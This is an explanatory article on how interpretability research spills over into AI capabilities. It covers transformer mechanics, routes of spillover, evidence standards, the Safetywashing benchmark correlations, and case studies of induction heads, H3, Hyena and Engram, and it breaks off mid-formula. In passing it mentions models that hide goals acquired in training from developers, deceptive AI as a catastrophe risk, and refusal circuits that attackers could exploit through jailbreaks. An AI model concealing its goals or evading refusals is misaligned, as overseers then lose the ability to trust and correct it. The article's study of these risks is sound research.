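# Which kinds of interpretability research do most to make AI systems more capable

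## What is capability spillover from interpretability research?

Capability spillover from interpretability research occurs when someone builds an AI model that performs better or costs less to run by using a research result that had a different stated purpose. Interpretability researchers try to explain the behaviour of neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, image generators and most other current AI. They examine the arithmetic steps a network uses to turn an input into an output, as well as the input and output themselves. Many of them hope to make AI safer this way. For example, a developer who knows why a model refuses one dangerous request and answers another has a better chance of making it refuse both.

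Researchers can make discoveries inside these programs because nobody writes them by hand. Developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers from AI companies, nonprofits and universities.

### How a language model works

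A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes the transformer as the dominant architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a large model. These lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and every layer adds something to each list. The numbers that a network computes at an internal layer while processing an input are its activations, and they are the raw material of most interpretability work. With a few details left out, layer $\ell$ computes

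$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h' + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h').$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the activations from the layer below, $\mathrm{Attn}$ is the output of the attention heads, and $\mathrm{MLP}$ (multi-layer perceptron) is the output of the feed-forward layer. Both components only add to the running total, so the final activations are the original token lists plus every component's contribution. A researcher can therefore separate out what a single component contributed.

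An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each token it computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token so far to get one score per token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then adds the weighted average of the values to the list of numbers that represents the current token. In the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", a head at "cabinet" might put most of its weight on "keys" and carry over the information that the subject is plural, which makes "are" a likelier next word than "is". A layer runs many heads in parallel. Because each head compares every token with all the tokens before it, the amount of computation grows with the square of the text's length.

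The feed-forward layer treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's list of numbers by a matrix to get a much longer list, applies a simple function to each number (the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Barez and colleagues say that, roughly, attention moves information between tokens, while feed-forward layers transform it and often retrieve facts. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

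The entries of all these matrices are the model's weights, and a large model has billions or more. Training sets the weights, which start out random. The model predicts the next token of some real text, and the training software computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The software then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text, then train the model further on instructions, human ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check.

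Inference means running the finished model with its weights fixed, and the developer pays for it on every request. Making inference cheaper can also make a system more capable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have recently improved their systems through "inference-time scaling", which means letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. If the cost of inference halves, the same budget pays for twice as many of those steps.

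### Five kinds of research

The work that people call interpretability varies a good deal in what it is after. Five kinds matter for the comparison.

- Circuit analysts ask which components of a network carry out a given computation, and how. A circuit is a set of connected components that does one identifiable job. The best-known example is the induction head circuit, in which two attention heads together continue a repeated pattern. If "Okafor" followed "Dr" earlier in a text, the pair makes "Okafor" more probable the next time "Dr" comes up.
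- Researchers who read and steer representations ask what information a model's activations hold, and what happens when one changes it. For reading they often use a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to tell whether some property is present. For steering they add a fixed direction, a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, which makes each feature easier to interpret.
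- Researchers on training dynamics and the science of deep learning ask how abilities form during training, and how performance depends on a model's size, data and settings. Their products include scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict the loss from size, data and computing power, and rules for tuning a small model and reusing the settings on a large one.
- Efficiency-oriented researchers ask which parts of the computation a model can do without, or do more cheaply. One of their objects is the attention sink, a token (often the first) that receives a large share of attention without carrying relevant content. Softmax weights have to add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still put its weight somewhere.
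- Researchers who audit models for deception ask whether a model is hiding something from its users or developers, for instance a goal that it acquired in training and does not disclose when asked.

The boundaries of interpretability research are loose. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, presents the study of training dynamics as a safety method, because researchers who could see the circuits behind deception or hacking as they form could step in before the model is finished. The science of deep learning fits the name "interpretability" least well, since researchers can fit a scaling law without looking at a model's activations. It still belongs in the comparison because Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, has suggested that worries about interpretability may be a special case of a worry about basic machine learning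 research in general, and whether he is right depends on how interpretability compares with that research.

### What counts as spillover

Capability spillover is the use of a research result to make AI systems more capable or cheaper when that was not the result's stated purpose. The result can affect a model's architecture (the design of its network), training, or inference, and this influences how easily the spillover spreads. Someone usually has to train a model to use a new architecture or training method, and few organisations can afford to do that for the largest models. Many inference methods, however, work on existing models.

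Writers on AI safety often call the same thing a "capability externality", borrowing economists' word for a side effect on third parties. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, a publication of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives the standard example, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. The method improves both safety and performance.

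The definition excludes misuse and capability gains that the researchers sought from the start. Barez and colleagues warn that a published account of the circuit behind a model's refusals could help attackers write requests that do not trigger it. That would be harmful, but it would not make the model more capable. If a team studies attention to make it faster and succeeds, the speedup is not spillover either. This second exclusion matters most for efficiency work, where speed is often the declared goal. Such results still show how much an engineer can gain by looking inside a model, and the same finding would count as spillover if it came from a team that only wanted an explanation.

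### Three routes

The most useful account of how spillover happens is Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan's April 2023 forum post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* They wrote it for colleagues who worried that their findings might speed up AI development more than they helped to make it safe. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the mechanisms inside a network, as in circuit analysis.) They describe three routes for spillover.

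Interpretability work can produce a capability gain directly. For example, a team might redesign the feed-forward layer so that each unit responds to a single concept, purely to make the network readable, and find that the new network predicts text better than the old one. In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. The closest case was a paper on an activation function called SoLU, which improved interpretability with almost no loss in performance. Casper, whose comments they printed, thought that techniques that make a network easier to read tend to make it worse at its task.

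Interpretability research can also motivate somebody else's idea. Suppose circuit analysts publish an explanation of how a model matches opening and closing brackets, without improving any model themselves. A designer at another company, who is working on a replacement for attention that takes less compute, reads it, sees that her design has no means of matching brackets, and adds one. By 2023, two papers on new architectures, including the H3 paper, had cited work on induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors had confirmed this to Hobbhahn and Chan.

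Interpretability research can also supply tools that speed up ordinary capability work. Suppose a developer wants her model to stop losing minus signs in long calculations. She could adjust the training, run a long test, and start again if the score has not moved. A probe that shows early on whether the model's activations track the sign would let her drop a bad variant after an hour.

Some kinds of spillover are much easier to document than others. When interpretability research motivates capabilities work, the resulting paper usually cites it, although an author may also cite a paper out of courtesy. Companies publish almost nothing about faster debugging, since they have little reason to explain how their engineers found a fault. Any count of published cases will probably miss most of the spillover from debugging.

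Hobbhahn and Chan thought that interpretability research had so far contributed little to capabilities. They wrote that most capability advances had come from high-level insight combined with trial and error, and very few from detailed study of particular networks. They did not find this especially reassuring, because interpretability might have been too immature to be much use for either safety or capability, and that could change.

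Readers of the post suggested that interpretability research may also improve capabilities by training better engineers. One commenter argued that the interpretability essays of Chris Olah, a founder of circuit analysis, appear on so many machine-learning syllabuses that they must be having this effect. Another replied that courses use them because they are interesting and well presented, and offered even odds that no interpretability piece by Olah would be among the ten works that good engineers recommend most. The first commenter was willing to take the other side of the bet, but only at two to one. Nobody seems to have run the survey. If the effect exists, it is too diffuse to trace to any single finding, which is a reason to keep to the three routes, though they may not be complete.

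### Improvement as an aim of the field

Some interpretability researchers count capability gains among the field's goals. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, and they mention "improved network design" as one such goal. Their list of the field's ultimate aims includes better inference and training as well as monitoring models for dangerous behaviour. They also devote a short section (3.4) to the subject, covering three kinds of use.

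For inference, they hope that researchers can find the parts of a computation that a model could skip without changing its final output. They also hope to improve distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, by identifying what the small model lacks and teaching it that. For training, they suggest tracing a model's predictions back to particular training examples to choose better data. They would also like to match sudden drops in the loss to the abilities that appear at the same moment. Knowing which components serve a task might let developers retrain only those, with much less compute than usual. Finally, they hope to work with mechanisms that models have already learned by intervening in the computation to repair faulty reasoning, combining the weights of several models, and moving representations from one model to another.

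The section cites studies for most of these items, but they are nearly all possibilities, and the list shows what researchers want more than what they have achieved. The review also pools its contributors' views, with a note that no single author need agree with all of it. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, is more insistent. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he calls for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement, and he credits the study of attention sinks and related oddities with numerous fundamental improvements already. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the review's 29 authors, took nearly the opposite view in the 2023 post. He wanted a field that prizes scientific understanding, and said he would be sad to see one where pushing hard on making models better was the high-status thing to do.

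### Spillover and the overall balance

Judging whether a kind of research does more good than harm takes at least three estimates: how much it spills over, how much it helps safety, and how much harm a given gain in capability does. Researchers do not agree on the last two. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it is unclear how much practical value, if any, mechanistic interpretability offers beyond other techniques. The harm is hard to estimate because a gain in capability can serve both good and bad uses, as when a cheaper model saves money for hospitals and fraudsters alike.

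A project with no capability spillover may still waste money if it does nothing for safety, and a project with a lot of spillover may still be worth doing. Hobbhahn and Chan give the example of someone who believes that deceptive AI is the danger most likely to end in catastrophe, and that nobody can deal with it without understanding what goes on inside the models. That person would accept a fair amount of spillover. The usual advice to safety researchers, as in the textbook chapter *Safety and General Capabilities*, is to speed up safety relative to capabilities, which requires estimating the effect on both. The comparison of research kinds that follows covers only the effect on capabilities.

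## How can anyone tell whether a finding really improved AI systems?

A claim of spillover is true only if some change made AI systems better or cheaper and an interpretability finding was the reason somebody made that change. Papers often have decent evidence for only one of these. An engineer may show in a day of testing that a new component helps but be vague about where the idea came from, while another may name the exact finding that inspired a component that does little.

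### Four levels of evidence

The cases sort fairly well into four levels: the finding was cited as inspiration, was shown to help in a controlled test, was adopted in a widely used model, or was shown to have made a difference, meaning that without it AI systems would have been worse or would have improved later. These levels can be applied to the earlier example of the designer who reads how a model matches brackets and builds bracket matching into her replacement for attention.

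If a researcher's paper credits an interpretability finding for a new component, the finding counts as "cited as inspiration", which anyone can check by reading the paper. But she may have found the component by trial and error and come across the finding while writing up, then cited it as a courtesy or to make the design look principled. Dated drafts would show which came first. Without them, one can ask her, as Hobbhahn and Chan did for the two architecture papers.

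Even in large numbers, citations are weak evidence that a finding improved AI systems. For *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation graph of 185,384 papers around the two main conferences on language processing. Most citations of influential interpretability papers were for background. Of the 50 most cited papers outside the subfield, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work, and the researchers concluded that interpretability probably did not drive the other 22 either. The results differed for less famous work. Of 456 papers from outside the subfield that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers, over a third proposed new methods.

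To test whether a component based on an interpretability finding improves a network, researchers can train the network with and without it, using the same data, computing budget and tuning effort, and repeat the runs from different random starting weights. If the version with the component performs better, the component helps at that size. The comparison can mislead if the version without it was poorly tuned, and the advantage may vanish in a larger network. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, criticize many interpretability papers for lacking rigorous comparisons with alternatives. They cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steer a model better than interpretability methods do. Even a fair test doesn't show that the explanation behind the component was right, because the component may help for a different reason.

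Adoption in a widely used model is easy to verify when the developer publishes the model's code or a technical report. It is good evidence that a component is useful, because the developer risked an expensive training run on it. But the developer may have changed many things at once and kept the component because nothing broke, or copied it from an earlier model out of habit. And even if every model uses a component, the finding its inventors cite may have played no part in its invention.

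Nobody can rerun history without the finding, so evidence that AI systems would be worse without it is always indirect. It would help to know that other teams had failed at the same problem for years, or that nobody reached the same design independently at about the same time. People often mistake a plausible story told afterwards for such evidence. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which an interpretability team publishes a result with implications for performance, and the rest of the field quickly takes it up and makes large gains. Even then, according to the post, the net advance may be smaller than it looks, presumably because the people who worked on it would otherwise have been improving models some other way.

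Few researchers have tried to measure whether a finding improved AI systems. Orgad and colleagues define an "action" as a decision that people would not have taken without the insight. They grade research on how concrete the proposed action is and how well somebody has validated it, but neither scale measures whether people would have taken the same decision anyway. Mosbach and colleagues surveyed 138 people, most of whom agreed that without interpretability and analysis, progress in language processing from 2019 to 2024 would have been slower, but not impossible. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than outsiders did. They may know the field better, or they may be judging it by its average paper while outsiders have read only the famous ones.

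### The dispute over the record

Lawrence Chan argued in 2023 that researchers had several times credited earlier interpretability work with capability advances, but that as far as he knew none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models, and in particular none had kept helping as models were scaled up. He attributed this to the "Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods given more computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. He did not conclude that researchers could safely publish everything. Because so few advances last, we learn little from each case, and one that does last could have a very large effect.

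Potts took the opposite view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (August 2025), citing "many clear cases" in which interpretability led to improvements. He gives several examples. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus found a state-of-the-art image classifier using a new method of attributing a network's decisions. The discovery of induction heads led to better versions of an alternative to attention, including H3. Work on causal abstraction, which matches a network's internals to a simpler causal model, improved steering, and the discovery of register tokens improved transformers that process images.

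These lists conflict less than they seem to, because most of Potts's examples are claims that a finding helped in tests, while Chan was asking for adoption in the best models at large scale. The image classifier does contradict what Chan literally wrote, since it was state of the art at the time, but Potts does not claim that its advantage lasted in larger networks. The record of successes is therefore long if a controlled test is enough proof, but short if lasting adoption is required.

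People disagree about whether the research behind the changes that did last counts as interpretability. Position encodings, which let a transformer keep track of the order of its tokens, are the clearest example. In the discussion around Chan's comment, someone asked which added structures besides attention had survived scaling, and the reply named residual connections (which add each layer's output to its input), layer normalisation and improved position encodings. Potts cites position encodings too. Researchers studied how transformers represent position, saw where the original scheme fell short, and designed encodings that helped make today's long context windows possible. Potts counts this as work "guided by interpretability in a broad sense", and says the ad hoc and intuitive analysis that precedes any major innovation "is still interpretability work".

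On that reading Chan's claim is false, but if every close look at a network counts, interpretability contributed to nearly all progress in AI, and it becomes pointless to ask which kinds of it spill over into capabilities. Mosbach and colleagues have a similar problem, because their category includes any work that deepens understanding of language models, even datasets that test for stereotypes by looking only at a model's outputs. One respondent objected that it was too broad. It seems better to count any examination of a network's internal computation, formal or not, whoever does it. This would exclude the stereotype datasets but still let Potts cite the studies of attention sinks. Position encodings would count to the extent that engineers looked inside the model to design them, which may vary from one design to another.

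### Measuring the entanglement

Some researchers would rather measure a method's effects than argue about its past influence. One proposal, made in the comments on *Request*, a LessWrong post that asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities, is to separate capabilities from safety by recording general scores for each, applying the method, and seeing which scores change. The commenter who proposed this was replying to someone who held that successful interpretability tools are bound to double as debugging tools for capability work. He was challenged to name one substantial advance that such research had "decisively influenced", and told that its side effects on capabilities were close to zero. A third person offered Hyena, an architecture whose designers cite the induction-heads work, with the caveat that Hyena still had to deliver what its paper promised. The citation alone doesn't show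 decisive influence.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, carried out a large study in this spirit, with one important difference. They did not apply methods to a model. They compared many finished models and asked whether the more capable ones also score higher on safety benchmarks. Their main analysis covers 26 chat models and twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They put the results in a table $B$ with one row per model and one column per benchmark, rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1, and found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most (the first principal component, $PC_1$). The capability score of model $i$ is

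$$\text{score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i .$$

This one number captured about 71 percent of the variation among the chat models. The team then computed the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. Spearman's measure compares rankings only. With $n$ models and $d_i$ the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

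It is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

In an invented example, five models, A to E, have capability scores of −2.1, −0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.9, and they score 41, 48, 55, 70 and 66 percent on a truthfulness quiz. Only D and E swap places between the two rankings, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. The same models resist 74, 52, 81, 58 and 63 percent of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Their ranks on this test are 4, 1, 5, 2 and 3, so the squared differences add up to 22 and $\rho = 1 - 132/120 = -0.1$. A developer could expect a better quiz score just from building a more capable model, but not better resistance to jailbreaks.

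Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low. For comparison, their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. They scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people or AI judges prefer the answers | MT-Bench; Chatbot Arena | 0.787; 0.621 |
| Knowledge of moral norms | ETHICS | 0.822 |
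| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.812 |
| Hard questions for research on supervising stronger AI | GPQA; QuALITY | 0.777; 0.888 |
| Coping with text chosen or altered to mislead | ANLI; AdvGLUE | 0.815; 0.655 |
| Social bias | Discrim-Eval; CrowS-Pairs; BBQ Ambiguous | 0.332; 0.285; −0.373 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three kinds of attack) | HarmBench | −0.284 to −0.428 |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −0.499 |
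| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.668 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP (three fields) | −0.811 to −0.875 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose with capability. Ren and colleagues also listed the usual verbal arguments for and against each research area and found that they predicted the measured correlations poorly.

The choice of metric can decide the result. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and one standard measure of it, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy on a general knowledge test. Another measure, the root mean squared calibration error, had a correlation of 0.201. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference within R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. The headline score had a correlation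 of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16. The second correlation was 0.85 when the team had tested nine models, and it fell as they added more. Two agent-safety scores also appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but this disappeared (+0.02) across eighteen. A correlation over a handful of models is very weak evidence, and many published correlations have this problem.

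Safety may also not be a single property that can correlate with capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, and its best-fitting analysis needed three separate factors to describe the scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) reports that capability benchmarks for the same concept rank models consistently, while safety benchmarks do not. These results weaken the safety half of the commenter's proposal more than the capability half, and detecting spillover requires only the capability half.

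However, correlations across models are the wrong tool for that. Suppose interpretability researchers add a steering vector to model C in the invented case, and its quiz score rises from 55 to 61 percent while its average on general capability tests stays at 62. The intervention has made the model more truthful with no visible spillover, even though the quiz has a correlation of 0.9 with capability across the five models. If the general average had risen to 66, this controlled test would have shown spillover. Ren and colleagues distrust such before-and-after comparisons as a norm for safety benchmarks, because developers tend to drop the control once a benchmark becomes popular and raise the score by building a bigger model. That is a fair worry about how developers advertise their models, but it doesn't make the comparison less suitable for judging a single method.

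### Influence that no benchmark records

*Safetywashing*, which people sometimes cite in arguments about spillover in general, does not measure interpretability. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research, their term for roughly what others call interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. For the same reason, they left out the detection of trojans (hidden triggers planted in a model), which the LessWrong commenter had given as an example of a safety metric.

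A benchmark would not be enough to show whether a finding improved AI systems. Benchmarks score models, but much interpretability research produces explanations, which can't be switched on and off in a model. An explanation of how a model matches brackets, for example, changes no score when it is published. If a model designer reads it two years later, any gain will show up in her model's scores, mixed with the effects of everything else she did.

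Interpretability's influence on how engineers think, which is at issue in the argument over Olah's essays, is even harder to trace. Some people in these debates doubt that the intuitions that matter most for capabilities came from interpretability. The survey by Mosbach and colleagues provides a little evidence that the influence is real. Among respondents who did not work on interpretability, 60 percent said that it gave them research ideas and 65 percent said that it had changed their view of what models can and cannot do. But 41 percent of all respondents were PhD students, and only one was an industry practitioner who does not do research, so the survey is weak evidence about the people who build commercial models.

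The same study shows that the public record is incomplete. Its starting set of conference papers excluded the big machine-learning conferences, as well as the blog and forum posts where much of the research on circuits appears. Even less is public about work inside companies. When a developer keeps a model's design secret, outsiders cannot check whether it contains a component that interpretability inspired, so evidence of adoption comes disproportionately from open models. Some of the secret cases would add to the tally of spillover, but laboratories also have little reason to announce that a published idea failed at scale.

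## Have circuit discoveries led to better model architectures?

Most claims that circuit analysis has improved AI architectures rest on the induction head, a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated pattern, and on architectures it inspired, such as H3. Another case, a memory module called Engram from the Chinese company DeepSeek, appeared in January 2026. Engram has gone much further into real products than those architectures, but the finding behind it describes a circuit only in a loose sense.

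### How an induction head works

Anthropic researchers first described induction heads in transformers with only two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. If "Dr Okafor" appears early in a text and the model has just reached a second "Dr", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" next.

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the token after it. The activations at "Okafor" now record that "Dr" came just before.
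2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "Dr". This query matches the keys of tokens that came after an earlier "Dr", so the head puts most of its weight on "Okafor".
3. The head copies the value from that position, which makes "Okafor" more probable as the next token.

The later head uses the earlier one's output, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this. The heads work even on a repeated string of random tokens, so they do not rely on a stored list of phrases.

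Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, suggested that this circuit might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict a text better as it reads more of it. They tracked the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token during the training of 34 transformers. In models with at least two layers, the drop grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A drop of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models never formed them and never learned much from context.

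Two experiments provided evidence beyond this coincidence. In one, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could mix each token's key with the key of the token before it, which lets a single layer form induction heads, something that normally takes two layers. One-layer models then learned from context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training. In the other, they deleted attention heads from small models. In models without feed-forward layers, deleting the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

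"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" acknowledges that its evidence is much weaker for large models. The study deleted no heads in its largest models and had few snapshots of their training. Induction heads and in-context learning could have appeared together because of something else, such as the model starting to combine its layers.

### What H3 took from induction heads

State-space models are a cheaper alternative to attention. They read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, called the state. For token $i$ with input $u_i$, such a layer computes

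$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the state, $y_i$ is the output, and training sets the four matrices. The state is no larger after a million tokens than after ten, so every new token costs the same to generate. A transformer has to keep the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. By 2022 state-space models did well on audio and time series but predicted text worse than transformers.

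In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated what state-space models lacked by training two-layer models on two artificial tasks. They cited Olsson and colleagues for the idea that such tasks account for most in-context learning. In the induction task, the model must repeat the token that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and must answer "2" when "a" appears again. Attention solved both tasks, but the existing state-space models did not. Fu and colleagues concluded that those models could not reliably remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens in different parts of a text.

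Their new layer, H3, supplies both abilities:

$$\text{output} = Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big).$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are queries, keys and values as in attention, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. Suppose the text contains "a 3". The inner state-space layer moves every key along by one place, so the key of "a" is available at "3". Multiplying that key by the value of "3" lets the "3" through because an "a" came just before it. The outer layer stores the result for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, its query multiplies the stored signal and "3" comes out. The shift does nearly the same job as the mixed keys in the one-layer experiment by Olsson and colleagues, although Fu and colleagues say that linear attention, an older method, loosely inspired the layer's form.

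They then trained 12-layer models of about 125 million parameters on web text, with the same settings for each. The table gives each model's perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens, so lower is better.

| Type of layer | Induction task (%) | Associative recall (%) | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers kept |
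|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 | – |

On its own, H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer. The hybrid results in the last column are weaker evidence for the value of the circuit work. Hybrids that kept two ordinary attention layers beat the transformer whether the other ten layers used H3 or Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction task, and the H3 version was only slightly better. Two attention layers seem to supply most of the recall that a model needs, so it probably matters little whether the other layers can do it too.

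Fu and colleagues scaled the H3 hybrid up to 2.7 billion parameters. It reached a perplexity of 5.4 on a large text collection, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. This comparison is looser because another team trained GPT-Neo. At 1.3 billion parameters, the hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer. The larger training runs also depended on FlashConv, a faster way of running these layers on graphics chips that did not come from interpretability research.

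Fu and colleagues cite interpretability as an inspiration for H3, which passed a controlled test at small scale. But someone might have built H3 without the induction-heads work. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others for the associative recall task, six years before Olsson and colleagues published. The later work gave them a reason to think the task mattered for real language, but a team studying why state-space models lagged behind could have used the task anyway.

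### Hyena, BASED and later hybrids

Several of the H3 researchers also worked on its successor, Hyena. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) describe their tests in *Hyena Hierarchy* as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and made them harder by using longer sequences and larger vocabularies. Hyena alternates token-by-token multiplication, which H3 also uses, with weighted sums over all earlier tokens, where the weights depend only on how far back each token is. Both operations take little compute. H3 is the special case with two rounds of these operations.

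A two-layer Hyena scored 97.2 percent on associative recall over 131,000 tokens, while H3 scored 0.6 percent and no other design that fitted in memory scored above 2.3 percent. On real text, a 355-million-parameter Hyena nearly matched a GPT-style transformer of the same size (perplexity 9.2 against 9.1) with about 18 percent less computation. The saving nearly disappeared in a smaller pair of models, and every language model in the study had fewer than a billion parameters. Perhaps most usefully for designers, the ranking of designs on the artificial tasks agreed with their ranking on real text, so a test that takes minutes could screen designs before a long training run.

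*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) reports a trade-off between the size of a model's state and how much it can recall. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because remembering a thousand pairs when each value could be any of 1,024 tokens takes at least 10,000 bits of storage. The paper's own architecture, BASED, combines linear attention with ordinary attention over a short window of recent tokens, and has a state of adjustable size. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, it matched the strongest of the efficient alternatives to attention. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) turned this style of testing into a protocol, with tasks such as recall from noisy text, selective copying and memorisation, and studied how the designs scale.

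It's unclear whether any widely used model of 2025 or 2026 builds on this work. Related layers have reached released models. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next contains Gated DeltaNet layers, a form of linear attention, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of the model's memory tables. But H3 itself builds partly on linear attention, so the resemblance doesn't show that Alibaba's engineers took anything from H3. A developer's report crediting the recall tests would settle the question for a given model. Without one, the H3 line has only reached the level of a controlled test, although a test could help someone choose between layers without leaving a trace in the finished model.

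### Why H3 alarmed safety researchers

Before H3, the fear that interpretability would speed up AI was mostly theoretical. Olsson and colleagues had presented their work as a step towards solving safety problems, and nine months later another team used it to design H3, a competitor to the transformer. The dispute that followed was one reason Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post about publishing.

H3 was also designed to handle longer texts. If a text grows from a thousand tokens to a million, attention has to compute about a million times as many scores. The work in an H3 layer grows in proportion to $N \log N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens, so it increases by a factor of about two thousand. People who expected long contexts to make AI much more powerful had reason to worry about this improvement. However, the H3 models that beat transformers all kept two attention layers, so part of their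 computation still grew with the square of the length.

Some of the critics argued that interpretability findings can serve either safety or capabilities, but that across the field most will end up serving capabilities, which are easier to improve and have more people working on them. One reply was that if there are many easy ways to improve capabilities, another one adds little, while a single workable approach to a hard safety problem could help a great deal. This reply is stronger for H3 than for a finding with no substitutes, since many teams were already looking for more efficient attention. Chan thought the paper should not change anyone's mind much in either direction, because similar papers had come and gone before.

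### Engram

Engram, developed by a team at Peking University and DeepSeek, addresses a different limitation of transformers. Many names and stock phrases span several tokens, and a transformer has no way to look them up, so it has to compute what they refer to, layer by layer, every time they appear. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bases this claim on interpretability research by Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) and Jin and colleagues (2025).

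They reproduce an example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, whose tool, PatchScope, turns the activations at a given layer into a written description. For the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the tool describes a country in the United Kingdom at the first two layers, a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort at layer 4, the title of the Prince of Wales's wife at layer 5, and Diana herself only at layer 6. On this reading, the model took six layers to identify a name that a dictionary lookup could identify in one step.

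Engram is that dictionary. For every token, it does the following.

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. A fixed formula, called a hash, turns each of these short phrases into row numbers in a very large table. There are eight hashes for each length, so two phrases that happen to share a row under one will probably differ under the others.
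3. It reads those rows, which training has filled with numbers, and joins them into one list $e_t$.
4. It computes a gate $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1 that measures how well the retrieved list fits the current activations $h_t$, and adds the list to the activations in that proportion.

Leaving out a small smoothing step, the last part is

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_t)^\top\, \mathrm{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha_t W_V e_t,$$

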